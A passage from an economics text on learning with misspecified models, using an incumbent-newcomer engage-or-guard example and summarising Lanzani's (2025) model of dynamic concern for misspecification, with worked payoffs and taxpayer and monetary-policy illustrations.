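The newcomers in the running example follow fixed rules, so a false belief cannot give the incumbent this kind of advantage. The conditional newcomer does respond to the incumbent, but only after seeing each action. An incumbent that knows the newcomer's rule can engage and earn 0.70, while one that guards because of a false label earns nothing.

This changes if newcomers can recognise an incumbent's model and adapt to it. Suppose a newcomer wants the incumbent to engage but prefers to help as little as possible. An incumbent that correctly learned the helping rate would engage at any rate above 50%, so the newcomer could help just over half the time and leave it with almost nothing. An incumbent that considers only the original two types eventually guards against anyone who helps less than 64% of the time, so the newcomer would have to help slightly more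 often than that, and the incumbent would earn about 0.28 a round.

The misspecified model would then protect the incumbent, and competition could spread it. But the incumbent still loses 0.20 a round by using this model with a newcomer that helps a fixed 60% of the time and cannot adapt. Which effect is larger depends on how many newcomers understand and adjust to the incumbents they meet.

### Agents that distrust their own models

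The agents considered so far act as if their current model were true. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, considers an agent that fears the truth is missing from its list and becomes less worried when its model explains the past well. To evaluate an action, it takes each type's predictions and asks how much worse the real probabilities might be. Larger departures from the type carry a larger penalty. Its value for action a is

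V(a) = Σ μ(θ) · min over p of [ E_p(u) + KL(p‖p_θ)/λ ],

where μ(θ) is its belief in type θ, p is any alternative to the type's predictions for that action, E_p(u) is the expected payoff under p, and λ is its concern about misspecification. If λ is close to zero, departures are so heavily penalised that the agent trusts its types. If λ is very large, it prepares for the worst.

In the running example, for a type that helps with probability q when engaged, the minimum is

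−(1/λ) · ln( q · e^(−λ) + (1 − q) · e^λ ).

With λ = 1, the value of engaging an ally falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and the value of engaging an adversary falls from −0.60 to −0.81. Guarding is worth zero whatever the newcomer does, so concern never lowers its value. The incumbent must therefore be 53% sure that the newcomer is an ally before it will engage, up from 40%.

Lanzani proposes setting λ in proportion to how far the model's average log-likelihood falls below that of a broader set of alternatives. With a suitable proportion, this rule guarantees the agent a long-run average payoff almost as high as its best worst-case payoff, even if its model is badly wrong. If the model is nearly right, the rule also guarantees that the agent does almost as well as in the worst self-confirming equilibrium. An incumbent that guards forever against a reciprocator meets both guarantees, because its best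 worst-case payoff is zero and its mistake is one that can persist in a self-confirming equilibrium.

Caution helps when a wrong model leads an agent to do too much of something risky. For example, a taxpayer who mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on extra income works too much. In Lanzani's version, uncertainty about the rate matters more at higher incomes, so doubt about her model makes her work less, which is closer to the best choice. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held beliefs that simplified the tax schedule in this way, but 20% fewer acted on them. This fits the theory, although other explanations are possible.

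The guarding incumbent makes the opposite mistake and takes the risky action, engaging, too rarely. If it notices that the steady newcomer doesn't behave like an adversary, its concern rises and engaging looks even worse, so evidence that should correct the false label gives it another reason to guard.

Too much caution could even end successful cooperation. Suppose the incumbent is engaging with the conditional newcomer, which helps in 85% of rounds instead of the ally's 95%. Under Lanzani's recommended rule, concern stays limited, and an incumbent certain of "ally" keeps engaging as long as λ is below ln 19, or about 2.9. Lanzani also considers an overly demanding agent, whose concern keeps growing in response to small, lasting failures of its model. It ends up choosing the action with the best worst case, so it would guard against a newcomer that had been earning it 0.70 a round. A lenient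 agent, which attributes too much of the misfit to chance, behaves in the long run like the incumbent that fully trusts its types.

Concern about misspecification can also rise and fall. In Lanzani's account of monetary policy, a central bank follows a cautious policy whose results it understands, grows confident and tries a more aggressive one. The results surprise it, and it returns to the cautious policy. A guarding incumbent would not go back to engaging when its concern fell, because even with no concern it expects to lose 0.60 a round by engaging. Caution would favour engaging only if guarding were the riskier choice, for example if a newcomer could retaliate in ways that guarding did not block.
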